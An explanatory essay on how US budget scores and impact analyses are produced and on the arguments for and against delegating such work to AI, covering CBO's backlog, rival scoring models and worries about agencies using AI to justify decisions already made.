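# Risks of delegating official policy analysis and forecasting to AI systems

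## How governments produce budget scores, forecasts and impact analyses

Official policy analysis consists of the forecasts, budget estimates and impact studies that public bodies issue and that lawmakers or officials rely on. Examples include a finance ministry's growth forecast, a legislature's estimate of what a bill would cost, and an agency's study of the costs and benefits of a safety rule. Economists and budget analysts have long produced this work with spreadsheets, statistical models and a good deal of judgment. In the past few years, some have begun to do parts of it with AI systems, mainly large language models, which read and write text and computer code. Whether governments should delegate more to AI depends partly on what the work involves and which parts of it require judgment.

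Budget analysis in the United States is a useful example because the agencies that do it publish long accounts of their methods. Its main product is the score, an official estimate of how a bill would change government spending, revenue and deficits. A public body that produces scores is called a scorekeeper.

### The four US scorekeepers

Sarin's *Broken Budgeting* explains that Congress and the President each have two scorekeepers. Congress has the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency of about 270 people, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). The President has the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis. JCT and the Treasury office specialize in taxes and supply revenue estimates to CBO and OMB. Congress created CBO in 1974, when many members believed that President Nixon controlled OMB's figures.

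The Congressional Budget Act makes estimates by the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) the official ones for all tax legislation. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) therefore used JCT's estimates for the revenue provisions in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025), its score of that year's large tax and spending law. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), JCT handles income, payroll, excise, estate and gift taxes, while CBO usually estimates customs duties, fees, fines and Federal Reserve profits sent to the Treasury. A single bill can need estimates from both. For the climate and health law of 2022, JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants.

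OMB prepares the President's budget. It also enforces the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, which calls for automatic spending cuts when new laws add to the deficit on OMB's running tally, though Congress can vote to prevent the cuts. OMB generally uses its own estimates for the tally. CBO re-estimates the President's budget using its own economic forecast, so the same policy can have two official estimates.

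CBO's scores are advisory. The House and Senate budget committees decide whether a bill breaks a budget rule, and by custom they use the CBO and JCT figures. No law requires them to, as noted in *Selected Issues in Tax Reform* (2025), a background paper for members of Congress by the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

### The baseline

A score measures how a bill would change spending and revenue relative to a baseline, which is the projection of both without the bill. To build the baseline, CBO first forecasts the economy, including incomes and interest rates. It uses that forecast to project revenue from each major source and spending for every federal account, and then deficits and debt, over ten years.

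The projection generally assumes that current law stays in place. A tax cut due to expire in year four expires in the baseline, even if most people in Washington expect Congress to renew it. For this reason, CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018) describes the baseline as a neutral benchmark, not a prediction of budget outcomes.

Congress has written exceptions into the rule. CBO must assume that most sizable spending programs continue past their expiry dates, and that Social Security pays full benefits even after its trust fund is exhausted. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) estimates that these and similar exceptions account for $3.1 trillion of the deficit projected for 2026 to 2035. The largest program that CBO had to extend was food assistance for low-income households, at $1.1 trillion. A bill that only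 renewed that program would score at roughly zero, because the money is already in the baseline.

CBO itself makes some baseline choices. When an administration formally proposes a regulation, CBO typically includes in its baseline 50 percent of the budgetary effect the rule would have if it took effect, and 100 percent once the rule is final. The 50 percent reflects uncertainty about whether the rule will be adopted and in what form. This convention is reasonable, and politicians have fought over larger baseline conventions.

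### What a score includes

A score covers ten years for taxes and for mandatory spending, which is spending required by standing law, such as Social Security benefits. It typically covers five years for programs that Congress funds annually. No economic principle requires these windows. Sarin recounts that congressional budget plans covered one year in the 1970s, three in the 1980s and often five in the 1990s. The window matters most for policies whose costs come early and whose returns come late. A program that costs money in year one and pays it back in year eleven gets the same ten-year score as a program that costs the same amount and never pays anything back. CBO can describe later effects in the text of an estimate, but the headline figure excludes them.

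Within the window, analysts distinguish three layers of effect. If the corporate tax rate rises, the mechanical effect is that the same profits yield more tax. The behavioral effect is that some companies will reorganize as partnerships or similar businesses that do not pay the corporate tax, so revenue will rise by less. The macroeconomic effect is that companies may invest less, which may shrink the economy and reduce other tax receipts. A conventional score includes the first two effects and holds the size of the economy fixed, while dynamic scoring adds the third. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) call the exclusion of economy-wide effects a long-standing convention that CBO and JCT follow by design.

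Conventional scores also leave out interest on any extra debt. CBO estimated that the 2025 tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034. American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* points out that this figure excludes both interest and the law's effects on the economy.

Dynamic scoring can substantially change a cost estimate. JCT estimated that the 2017 tax law would cost $1.436 trillion over ten years under conventional scoring and $1.071 trillion, about a quarter less, after counting feedback from a larger economy. The size of the feedback depends heavily on the model. CRS describes three models that JCT uses. In the first, people expect today's wages and interest rates to continue. In the second, they plan over a whole lifetime with perfect foresight. In the third, they plan over an infinite future under some uncertainty.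 When JCT analyzed an extension of the 2017 law's expiring provisions for individuals, the three models projected output increases of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 percent respectively, while CBO estimated 0.1 percent. The models differ in how strongly people respond to taxes and in whether government borrowing crowds out private investment. A dynamic score therefore depends on a judgment about how much weight each model deserves, and economists disagree about that.

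### From bill text to published number

Budget scoring usually begins before a bill exists. A committee's staff describe an idea or send draft language to CBO and ask what the proposal would cost. Analysts reply by phone, by email or in a meeting, sometimes with figures for several versions. The staff then revise the text, often to hit a target. One congressional drafter, whom Sarin quotes from an earlier survey, said that "in tax and spending programs you live and die by the score." CBO keeps these preliminary estimates confidential until the proposal becomes public, so they may already have shaped the bill by the time a formal estimate is published. CBO handles thousands of such requests a year and publishes about a thousand formal estimates.

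CBO is legally required to publish a cost estimate when a full committee approves a bill. It then reads the text, researches the likely effects, quantifies them and writes up the result.

Reading a bill is hard because its cost often depends on how an agency will interpret the text. CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2019 bill on medical care for Native Americans in detention. The Indian Health Service believed that the bill could require it to provide much more care. CBO's analysts talked to committee staff and to the agency that runs the detention centers, and concluded that the bill only settled which clinic was responsible for whom. They estimated no significant cost, but the estimate would have been higher under the Health Service's interpretation.

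CBO's estimate for one provision of the 2025 law shows both the research and the arithmetic. Section 71301 ended health insurance tax credits for several groups of immigrants, including asylum applicants and refugees. CBO first used government records to count the people in those groups. It adjusted the count to match its own population projections and to reflect court rulings and administrative actions up to April 10, 2025, the cut-off it used for the whole law. It then estimated how many of those people would meet the other conditions for the credit, such as income limits, and what share of them would enroll. For the enrollment estimate, it relied on evidence that recent immigrants use federal benefits less than similar people born in the country. CBO concluded that an average of 800,000 fewer people a year would have insurance from the subsidized marketplaces over ten years. It did not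 break the figure down by immigration status, partly because one person can hold more than one status.

Reviewers at several levels of CBO check an estimate before it is released, including for consistency with the baseline and the economic forecast. CBO sends the finished document to the bill's sponsor and the relevant committees and posts it online soon afterwards, often with a section explaining the basis of the estimate. Outsiders cannot always reproduce the number because many of CBO's models use tax records and other data that it cannot legally release.

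### A toy score

Suppose that a bill creates a cash benefit of $2,000 a year. Analysts estimate that 10 million people would be eligible and that 60 percent of them would claim it, a share that budget analysts call take-up. Then:

10 million × 0.60 × $2,000 = $12 billion a year, or $120 billion over ten years.

The program is new, so the baseline contains no spending on it and the score is the full $120 billion. The multiplication is simple, but estimating the inputs takes skill.

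The estimated number of eligible people depends on how analysts read the bill and which records they trust. When Congress extended benefits to veterans who had served in the seas near Vietnam, the Defense Department could say how many had served there. CBO still had to estimate how many were alive, how many had an illness that the law covered, and how many already received payments.

Take-up is a guess about behavior. For a 2020 bill that gave service members longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, CBO had only limited information from federal agencies and assumed 75 percent participation. The $2,000 is also uncertain, because a real program may pay some people for only part of a year or tie the benefit to prices. Multiplying by ten assumes that payments start at once and never change.

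| Change to the toy score | Ten-year total |
|---|---|
| None | $120 billion |
| Take-up is 50 percent | $100 billion |
| Take-up is 70 percent | $140 billion |
| Take-up is 20 percent in year one, 40 percent in year two, then 60 percent | $108 billion |
| The benefit grows 2.5 percent a year after the first year | $134 billion |
| Payments begin in year three | $96 billion |
| Each claimant loses $300 a year of another federal benefit | $102 billion |

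Combining these assumptions widens the range of totals. Take-up of 50 percent with payments from year three gives $80 billion, and take-up of 70 percent with a growing benefit gives $157 billion. The bill's text would settle some of these points, such as the start date, but not take-up, and an analyst could defend a high or a low figure without making an arithmetic error.

CBO nevertheless publishes one number, because budget rules require one. A bill either stays within a committee's spending limit or exceeds it, and a range of $80 billion to $157 billion could not show which. CBO aims for the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes, so that the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. Finding the middle takes care when outcomes are lopsided. For a 2023 bill to reimburse towns for cleaning up hazardous spills, CBO expected about 80 incidents a year at an average of $230,000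 each, or about $18 million a year. Because it expected most spills to cost less than that average and a few to cost several times more, multiplying 80 by the cost of a typical spill would have given too low an estimate.

Sarin objects that single numbers give lawmakers a false sense of certainty. She cites President Biden's plan for universal preschool, which CBO scored at $109 billion over a decade. That figure rested on assumptions about which states would join and how many parents would enroll their children. CBO does discuss uncertainty in its documents, but the debate focuses on the point estimate.

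### Why a score is harder to check than a forecast

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, so anyone can check it against the outcome. Once next year's inflation rate is published, for example, it can be compared with CBO's forecast. A score is an estimate of the difference between the budget with a bill and the budget without it. Only one of those budgets can ever be observed, depending on whether Congress passes the bill, and Congress rejects many of the bills that CBO scores.

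CBO describes a score as "the difference between two uncertain elements", and the uncertainty in the score is not simply the sum of the two. Suppose analysts expect a program to cost $100 billion under current law and $110 billion under a bill. If a recession raises both figures by $5 billion, the forecast was wrong but the score of $10 billion was still right. An accurate forecast of total spending can also hide a bad estimate of the bill's effect.

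Spending on new programs is easier to trace because the Treasury records what it pays out. The toy benefit would have its own line in the accounts, although the $300 that claimants lose elsewhere would not. The effects of changes to existing activities are much harder to trace. In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) extra money for tax enforcement, and CBO estimated that it would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. A congressman later complained that collections had reached only $1.3 billion. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion came from a few specific initiatives and that the IRS had not tracked everything the new money produced. Even full records would not have shown what the IRS would have collected without the money.

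A forecasting method can therefore build a track record within a few years, while a scoring method can build a partial one at best. This is true whether a person or an AI system makes the estimate.

### Regulations, and fiscal institutions in other countries

Federal agencies also make binding rules, under powers granted by statute. In a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from the public, and respond to the significant ones when it explains the final rule. People affected by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if it finds the agency's reasoning arbitrary. For rules with large economic effects, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 also requires a regulatory impact analysis, in which the agency estimates the rule's costs and benefits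 compared with what would happen without it, and considers alternatives. An office within OMB reviews the analysis. Like a budget score, the analysis compares two futures, but it covers effects on society as a whole, so analysts may have to put a dollar value on a prevented death or a cleaner river. The agency that writes the analysis is usually the one that wants the rule, whereas CBO has no bills of its own.

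Most other rich countries leave budget forecasts to the government of the day. Of the 36 countries that answered a 2023 survey reported in the OECD's *Quality Budget Institutions*, the finance ministry led the revenue forecast in 32 and the economic forecast in 22. Many countries now also have an independent fiscal institution, a publicly funded, non-partisan body that makes or checks the government's budget forecasts, of which CBO is an early example. Britain is the only OECD country to give such a body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, both the economic and the revenue forecasts for the budget. Slovakia's finance ministry still makes the forecasts, but the economic forecast becomes official only if at least half of a committee of ten independent institutions judges it prudent or realistic. Canada's finance department uses the average of private economists' forecasts. Casey, in *Independent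 Fiscal Institutions*, cites several studies that link independent fiscal institutions to smaller and less biased forecast errors, though governments that accept such a body may already have been more careful forecasters. Casey also notes that finance ministries still have the advantage in staff and information.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation here means that officials adopt the result of an AI system's analytic work without redoing the work themselves. The toy score gives a way to tell how much an agency has delegated.

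At the lowest level of delegation, an AI system finds studies of take-up in similar programs or writes code to count eligible people in a survey, and an analyst decides what to do with the output. CBO's staff already use AI to write code and documentation and to summarize draft legislation. At the next level, the system turns the analyst's numbers into the published explanation or writes the first version of an impact analysis for someone to edit. In both cases, people still choose the 10 million, the 60 percent and the $2,000.

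That changes when the system chooses the assumptions. It might read the bill, weigh the studies and propose 60 percent, with reasons, and the analyst might accept the figure because it looks sensible. But 50 or 70 percent would also look sensible, so a quick review would catch an absurd figure but probably miss a biased one. In the extreme case, officials adopt the system's $120 billion estimate without checking how the system reached it. This seems most likely to happen first during drafting, when committee staff want numbers quickly and the public does not see them.

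These degrees overlap more than they appear to. A bill summary that omits an exemption changes the number of people counted as eligible, and so does code that drops survey respondents with missing incomes. In both cases the system has made an assumption nobody asked for, and an analyst who does not check the bill or the data will carry it into the score.

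## The case for giving AI more of the work

The case for delegating more official analysis to AI starts from a shortage of analysts. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published 779 cost estimates for authorizing bills, which create or change programs. Its director, Phillip Swagel, expected it to write 900 in 2026 with fewer people, according to his testimony *The Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). CBO had 274 employees in March 2026 and would have to shrink to about 268.

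The cut stems from CBO's budget and has little to do with demand for its work. After an intruder got into some of CBO's email in the fall of 2025, the agency planned to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in 2026. Congress gave it an extra $2.75 million toward that cost, but funding for everything else stayed flat while payroll costs rose.

### The queue of unscored bills

CBO counts its unfinished cost estimates every quarter. It had 270 in preparation at the end of 2025, nearly all for bills that a committee had already approved, and 282 three months later (CBO, 2026). These counts, the two latest, come from *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times article based on the agency's quarterly reports.

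| Quarter ending | Estimates published in the quarter | Estimates in preparation at its end |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 166 | 270 |
| March 31, 2026 | 263 | 282 |
| June 30, 2026 | 248 | 353 |
| September 30, 2026 | 314 | 395 |

CBO published 314 estimates in the third quarter of 2026, 27 percent more than in the second, but its queue still grew by 42. This suggests that about 356 new estimates came due, so CBO would have needed to publish about 13 percent more just to keep the queue from growing. The calculation is rough because CBO publishes some estimates for bills that never enter the queue, and some bills leave it without an estimate. Bureaucracy Times also notes that it is unclear from the reports whether the queue is growing because of more bills, harder bills or too few staff.

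Waiting times vary widely. CBO published its estimate for an electric grid bill 13 days after the committee acted, while its estimate for a bill on lawsuits over stone countertops took about four months. Two other bills, one on carrying concealed guns across state lines and one on regulation of small businesses, were on all four quarterly lists, so each had waited at least nine months.

The queue does less harm to Congress as a whole than its length suggests. Swagel testified that CBO finishes an estimate before a floor vote in almost all cases, and that it asks committees and congressional leaders which work matters most to them. The leadership therefore probably has no immediate plan to bring many of the waiting bills to a vote. The delay mainly hurts the bills' sponsors, who cannot easily answer an opponent's claim that a bill is too expensive without an estimate.

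The shortage may do more damage earlier in the process, where nobody counts it. While a committee is still drafting a bill, CBO gives preliminary feedback only if it has time. A committee that gets an estimate for only one version of a benefit, instead of five to choose from, can only accept that design or guess at an alternative.

### What CBO plans to do with AI

At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator Jon Husted asked the heads of three agencies, including CBO's Swagel, how AI could improve their work. According to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama*, Swagel replied that there were "way more requests for cost estimates than we can provide". He hoped that AI tools would let CBO "get deeper into the backlog and satisfy more members."

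CBO's spending plans are modest. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $11.4 million for everything other than staff, including "artificial intelligence platforms", software maintenance, commercial data and equipment. It already has an initial AI strategy and governance framework and is developing further ones. Swagel described their aim as "responsible, secure, and mission-aligned use", and listed them among projects to protect the agency's networks and data. He did not specify in his testimony which parts of an estimate an AI system may draft, or how analysts should check them.

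CBO could also shorten the queue by hiring. Under the same budget request, it would grow to 285 people by refilling six posts and adding 11 new ones. Six of the new hires would work on budget analysis or cost estimates. The new hires would cost $800,000 in 2027, when most would work only part of the year. That is little compared with the sums in the bills CBO scores, so the shortage is partly Congress's choice.

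Still, one advantage of AI over permanent staff is that an agency can use a lot of it for a few weeks and then stop. Demand for cost estimates comes in bursts, as it did during work on the 2025 tax and spending law. CBO handles these bursts partly with assistant analysts who move from topic to topic and support senior colleagues. An AI system that could find precedents, write code and draft explanations on any topic would do a similar job, and several senior analysts could use it at once.

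### Work that AI already does in government

The British government's tool Consult uses a language model to sort the public's written responses to a consultation into themes, so that officials can see which points people raised and how often. In one exercise, according to government figures, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

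If the 22 hours cover all the staff time, the experts had less than 1.6 seconds for each response, so they cannot have reread every one. They could have examined the list of themes and a sample of the sorting. Reading and sorting by hand at one minute per response would have taken more than 800 hours, so the time saved is large even if the checks had needed to be several times longer.

Sampling works well for questions such as how many people complained about prices. If the tool sorts 3 percent of responses wrongly and the errors are scattered, the totals will barely change. Sampling is less useful for finding one unusual response that matters. A US agency must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and one engineer's letter about a flaw in the agency's calculations may be more significant than thousands of identical postcards. A random sample of 500 responses out of 50,000 has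 a 1 percent chance of including that letter. An agency could reduce the risk by having the system flag unusual responses for people to read, though it would depend on the system to recognize them.

Budget analysts also sometimes write programs that apply a bill's conditions to survey records, to estimate how many people would qualify for a benefit. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report from March 2025, documents four experiments on a similar task. They tested how well commercial language models could turn the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, into plain summaries, structured outlines of the logic, or working code. The aim was to speed up the software that decides individual claims. The models are now well out of date, but the division of labor is still relevant, because a model can draft the code and people who know the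 program can check it line by line against the written rule.

In both cases the AI system does work that would take people a long time, and they can compare its output with a text they already have. Some agencies want to go further. The US Transportation Department, for example, plans to have AI draft regulations.

### Competition for the official scorekeepers

A second argument concerns people outside government. A Washington Post opinion piece published on November 27, 2026, and listed by RealClearPolitics as *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026), argues that CBO will face more competition than ever and that this will be good for both Congress and CBO.

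CBO has had competitors for years. Marketplace's *There’s a new entrant in the “bill scoring” game* (2024) reported on the launch of the Budget Lab at Yale and named older groups that estimate the cost of bills, including the Tax Policy Center, the American Enterprise Institute and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The Budget Lab presented its work as a complement to CBO's. CBO must follow rules set by Congress, but an outside group can choose its own questions and time window, and could, for example, count savings that begin after year ten.

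There have been few groups like these because a scoring model takes a long time to build. Most tax models use microsimulation, which applies the tax rules to many individual records and adds up the results. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* describes how two freely available models do this. Each starts with a representative sample of taxpayer records, typically a public file from 2015 that modelers adjust to represent later years. A calculator works out each taxpayer's bill under current law and again under the proposal. The model then multiplies each difference by the number of taxpayers the record represents.

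To illustrate the steps, suppose that a bill gives each family with a child a credit of up to $500 against the income tax it owes, and that the model has only three records.

| Record | Families it represents | Tax owed now | Tax cut per family | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 million | $3,000 | $500 | $1.0 billion |
| B | 1 million | $200 | $200 | $0.2 billion |
| C | 1.5 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

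The credit would cost $1.2 billion a year. If another modeler assumes that wages have grown faster since 2015, so that the families in record B owe $500 and can use the whole credit, the cost rises to $1.5 billion, 25 percent more. Both modelers used the same bill and the same original data, and neither made an arithmetic error. The Congressional Research Service lists the adjustment of old data among the main reasons such models disagree, along with the choice of baseline and assumptions about how taxpayers respond.

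The Penn Wharton Budget Model builds its population differently. *Our Mission* describes an artificial population in which each household has more than 65 demographic and economic characteristics, which the group adjusts to match Census figures and other large datasets. The model connects that population to separate modules for taxes and Social Security.

AI can reduce the work in several of these steps. A language model can read a bill, propose changes to the calculator's code, run the model and write up the result. PolicyEngine, a simulation model of US taxes and benefits that anyone can use on the web, divides the work between AI and ordinary program code. The code calculates the amounts, and according to Digital Government Hub, the AI feature turns those calculations into explanations of why a household would gain or lose from a change. A mistake in the explanation would therefore not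 change the estimate. Jeffrey Wenger of the research institute RAND has described another budget model supported by AI tools, which RAND is linking to tax forms, corporate data and individual tax filings.

If building and running such models becomes cheap, a small research group or a single member's office could score a bill that CBO has not reached, or test a CBO score by changing one assumption at a time. In the toy score of a $2,000 benefit, the official estimate assumes that the program reaches 60 percent of eligible people. A critic who could show that similar programs reached only 50 percent would give CBO a reason to explain its assumption or revise it. This seems the most persuasive form of the competition argument, because outsiders would need to find particular errors but would not need to produce better totals than CBO's.

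CBO would keep its official role despite competition unless the budget committees gave up their custom of using CBO and JCT figures. A rival score can influence the debate over a bill, and perhaps the official estimate, but the bill's sponsor cannot use it to satisfy a budget rule.

### Reasoning that outsiders could inspect

Outsiders can challenge an official estimate more effectively if they can see how analysts made it. In *A Good Start*, the newsletter writer libertylensecon complained that CBO had posted only six models on the code-sharing site GitHub in five years, and called on CBO and JCT to publish their code and data. CBO (2026) calls transparency a top priority, and the agency posted 16 new collections of code in the first quarter of 2026, including one for projecting the budgetary effects of tariffs.

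Published code shows how a model turns assumptions into a result, but it usually shows much less about why an analyst chose those assumptions. A reader of the code for the toy benefit would find 0.60 for take-up, but might not learn which studies the analyst trusted or set aside, or whether a phone call to an agency settled the choice.

Nick Caputo's 2026 essay *AGI's bureaucratic future*, published by Pax Machina, argues that AI could open this kind of bureaucratic reasoning to inspection. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The idea is easy to apply to a budget score. An agency that uses an AI system can save the instructions it gave, the documents the system retrieved, the code it ran and every draft it wrote. An auditor who doubts the 60 percent figure can then look up the studies behind it.

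The auditor can also repeat the analysis, with or without changes. Running it 100 times unchanged would show whether the system nearly always proposes about 60 percent or ranges from 45 to 75. Removing one study would show how much the figure depends on it. Changing only the sponsor's party in the bill's text would show whether the party affects the estimate. Nobody can run these tests properly on a human analyst, who remembers the first answer and will probably notice what has changed.

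An agency would have to design for this by keeping the exact version of the model available, since a newer version might give a different answer. It could not publish logs that contain confidential tax records. Congress might also object, because CBO keeps its early estimates confidential while a committee is negotiating, and a full log would reveal the options the committee rejected. A trusted auditor with private access could deal with some of these problems, although the public would then see less.

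Even a complete record contains only the reasons the system wrote down, and those may differ from what actually produced the figure. Repeated runs are stronger evidence because they test what changes the answer without relying on the system's explanation. The economist James Broughel has criticized Caputo's argument on different grounds, saying that agencies often choose a policy first and analyze it afterwards.

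### What the case assumes

All of these arguments assume that AI systems are accurate enough, and how accurate they need to be depends on the use. A rough estimate may help when a bill would otherwise have none, provided readers know it is rough. An official score has to meet a stricter standard because it determines whether a bill fits within a spending limit under budget rules. Suppose a committee may spend $110 billion, and the hypothetical benefit costs $100 billion at 50 percent take-up and $120 billion at 60 percent. If actual take-up would be 60 percent, an AI system that consistently underestimated take-up by ten percentage points would wrongly place the benefit within the limit, even though each of its estimates might look reasonable.

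They also assume that checking an AI system's work takes less time than doing the work. Suppose an estimate takes 40 hours of staff time, and 16 of those hours go to reading, coding and writing that an AI system could do with 4 hours of an analyst's help. The table shows how different amounts of additional checking would affect output, applied to the 314 estimates that CBO published in the third quarter of 2026.

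| Extra hours of checking per estimate | Total staff hours | Change in output | Estimates per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | +43 percent | 449 |
| 6 | 34 | +18 percent | 369 |
| 12 | 40 | None | 314 |

If about 356 new estimates join the queue each quarter, it would shrink by 93 a quarter with no extra checking and by only 13 with six hours of it. With 12 hours, the queue would keep growing. The hours are invented to illustrate that moderate checking can use up most of the gain. Members might also request more estimates once they learned that estimates had become faster. AI is already helping to produce proposals that need scores. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used an AI tool to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and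 tax cuts. The tool drafts text to comply with a Senate rule on what a budget bill may contain.

Some tasks will probably take more effort to check than others. An analyst can compare a summary with the bill, or test code on a family whose benefit is easy to calculate by hand. There is nothing similar to compare a take-up rate with, so a serious check means rereading the studies, which is most of the original work. This suggests that agencies would save the most effort on tasks at the lower levels of delegation.

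Some delays come from a lack of access to data, not a lack of staff time. CBO used to receive data on the incomes of student aid recipients from the Education Department. In 2024 the department began to get some of that information directly from the IRS, which made it tax data that CBO has no legal authority to see. Swagel warned that the change would significantly reduce CBO's ability to analyze student grants and loans. An AI system would lack the same data. CBO has requested a change in the tax code to fix the problem.

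The competition argument further assumes that rival scores will inform lawmakers more than they confuse them. One difficulty is that rivals may share their mistakes. Many outside models start from the same public tax file, and their builders may use the same few language models to interpret bills. If each of *n* estimates has a typical error of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

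σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors in ten estimates are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the average has a typical error 68 percent smaller than a single estimate's. If ρ is 0.8, the reduction is only 9 percent. Ten scores that agree would then look like strong confirmation, but the other nine would add little information to the first.

Rivals with independent errors create a different problem, because a bill's sponsor can choose among their scores. Suppose 20 groups score the $120 billion benefit, with unbiased errors that are typically about $15 billion. The lowest score will on average be about $92 billion. A sponsor who quotes only that figure understates the cost by almost a quarter, even though no group tilted its estimate. With a cheap AI scoring tool, one office could do the same by running the tool 20 times with slightly different assumptions and publishing the result it liked best.

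Lawmakers could limit this kind of selection by agreeing in advance on how to use outside estimates. Canada's finance department, for instance, averages private forecasts, so it cannot pick the most convenient one. Congress has no comparable rule for rival scores of a bill.

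## The case that agencies would use AI to justify decisions already made

An agency that has already chosen a policy still has to explain it, and AI could make the explanation longer and more polished without affecting the choice. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues this in reply to Caputo's claim that AI could open bureaucratic reasoning to inspection. He says Caputo has described the agency's production function (how much work it can get from its staff and tools) but left out its objective function (what its officials are trying to achieve), which better tools don't change.

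Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 million a year and the agency values each prevented death at $10 million. The benefits exceed the costs only if the rule prevents more than ten deaths a year, and the available studies support estimates from 7 to 12. Officials who have already decided to issue the rule will want 12, which gives a benefit of $120 million. An AI system can find the studies that support 12 and write a fluent defense of them in minutes. It could do the same for 8, but these officials won't ask it to. Officials who wanted to know whether the rule was worthwhile could use the same system to compare the studies, and might drop the rule.

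Caputo sums up the worry as "scrutability theater", in which agencies adopt AI to look open to inspection while working much as before. An agency could publish its prompts, studies and calculations, and get every step from the 12 deaths to the $120 million right, without revealing that its head had settled on the rule months earlier. Broughel objects that Caputo assumes "the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used".

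It is hard to measure how often agencies justify decisions they have already made. Broughel himself cites a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Almost all of the 52 program offices surveyed reported that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their proposed rules. But Jones and Ünel write in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies essentially finish a rule before they invite comments, then use the final version to protect the rule against lawsuits. Both accounts can be true if comments mostly change a rule's details and rarely its direction.

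### Cheap comments and flooded dockets

Broughel thinks that AI could also degrade the information that agencies get from public comments on proposed rules. A detailed comment used to require expert knowledge and perhaps a lawyer's time, so an official could infer that the sender had a real stake in the rule and probably knew something about it. The official can no longer infer either, because AI can write an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing.

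Broughel compares this with the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose that good cars are worth $10,000 and bad ones $4,000, and that half the cars for sale are good. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car will then withdraw, so good cars disappear from the market even though people want to buy them. Buyers will pay only $4,000 for the bad cars that remain.

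A docket could unravel in a similar way. Suppose a rule attracts 100 detailed comments, 80 of them from well-informed firms, and agency staff have time to study 100. Each firm must spend $5,000 on research to comment, has $50,000 at stake, and has a 20 percent chance of getting the rule changed if staff study its comment. Its expected gain is $10,000, so commenting is worthwhile. AI then adds 1,900 comments that look just as expert. If staff pick 100 of the 2,000 at random, they will study only about four of the 80 useful ones. A firm's expected gain falls to $500, so it doesn't comment, and staff have even less reason to read the docket.

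Fake comments are older than generative AI. The New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules for internet providers were fake. Staff can set aside thousands of near-identical messages fairly quickly, but they would need much longer to dismiss a fake that reads like an engineer's report.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect because an agency can inspect a comment, while Akerlof's buyers cannot inspect the car. Staff can check a calculation in a comment regardless of who sent it. An agency that ignored detailed comments altogether would risk losing in court. The old cost of commenting also kept out some people with useful knowledge but little money. Broughel notes that the largest regulated firms have long dominated the process, and that some have flooded dockets with technical material that others could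 not afford to answer. AI would let a small firm write a competent comment, but it would also let many more groups try to flood dockets.

Much therefore depends on whether agencies can check comments as easily as outsiders can produce them. Some already use AI on their dockets. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule. The tool helps little with Broughel's problem, because a well-informed comment is valuable for its facts, which a count of supporters and opponents leaves out.

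### Inspection by Congress, courts and the public

In a note accompanying Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need reasons to use AI well and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI might supply some of those reasons, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly.

In the safety rule example, a congressional committee could have an AI system list the comments the agency failed to answer, check whether the cited studies support 12 deaths, and recalculate the benefits with 8. Experts would need a long time to do this by hand, so an agency can now expect many weak analyses to go unnoticed. Officials who expected a thorough check of every rule would have a reason to do better analysis.

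The reply is more convincing about errors than about motives. A committee could discover that the evidence for 12 deaths is weak, but a careful justification of a decision already made might contain no errors. Overseers also have their own incentives. A committee led by the President's party may not want to look very hard, and one led by the other party may call every disputed assumption a mistake.

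Outsiders may also lack access to the queries that officials give an AI system. Courts usually review a rule on the administrative record, the file of material that the agency considered, which typically excludes officials' internal conversations. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government* raises the question of whether a commissioner's queries to an AI system would have to be published. If courts treat the queries like conversations with staff, Caputo's overseers will see the polished explanation but not the queries that produced it.

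### What a court asks of a rule's reasoning

Judges who review a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act's "arbitrary and capricious" standard ask whether the agency considered what it had to consider and gave a reasonable explanation based on the evidence, not whether they would have chosen the same policy. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's list of four ways a rule can fail this standard. An AI draft could lead to each of them.

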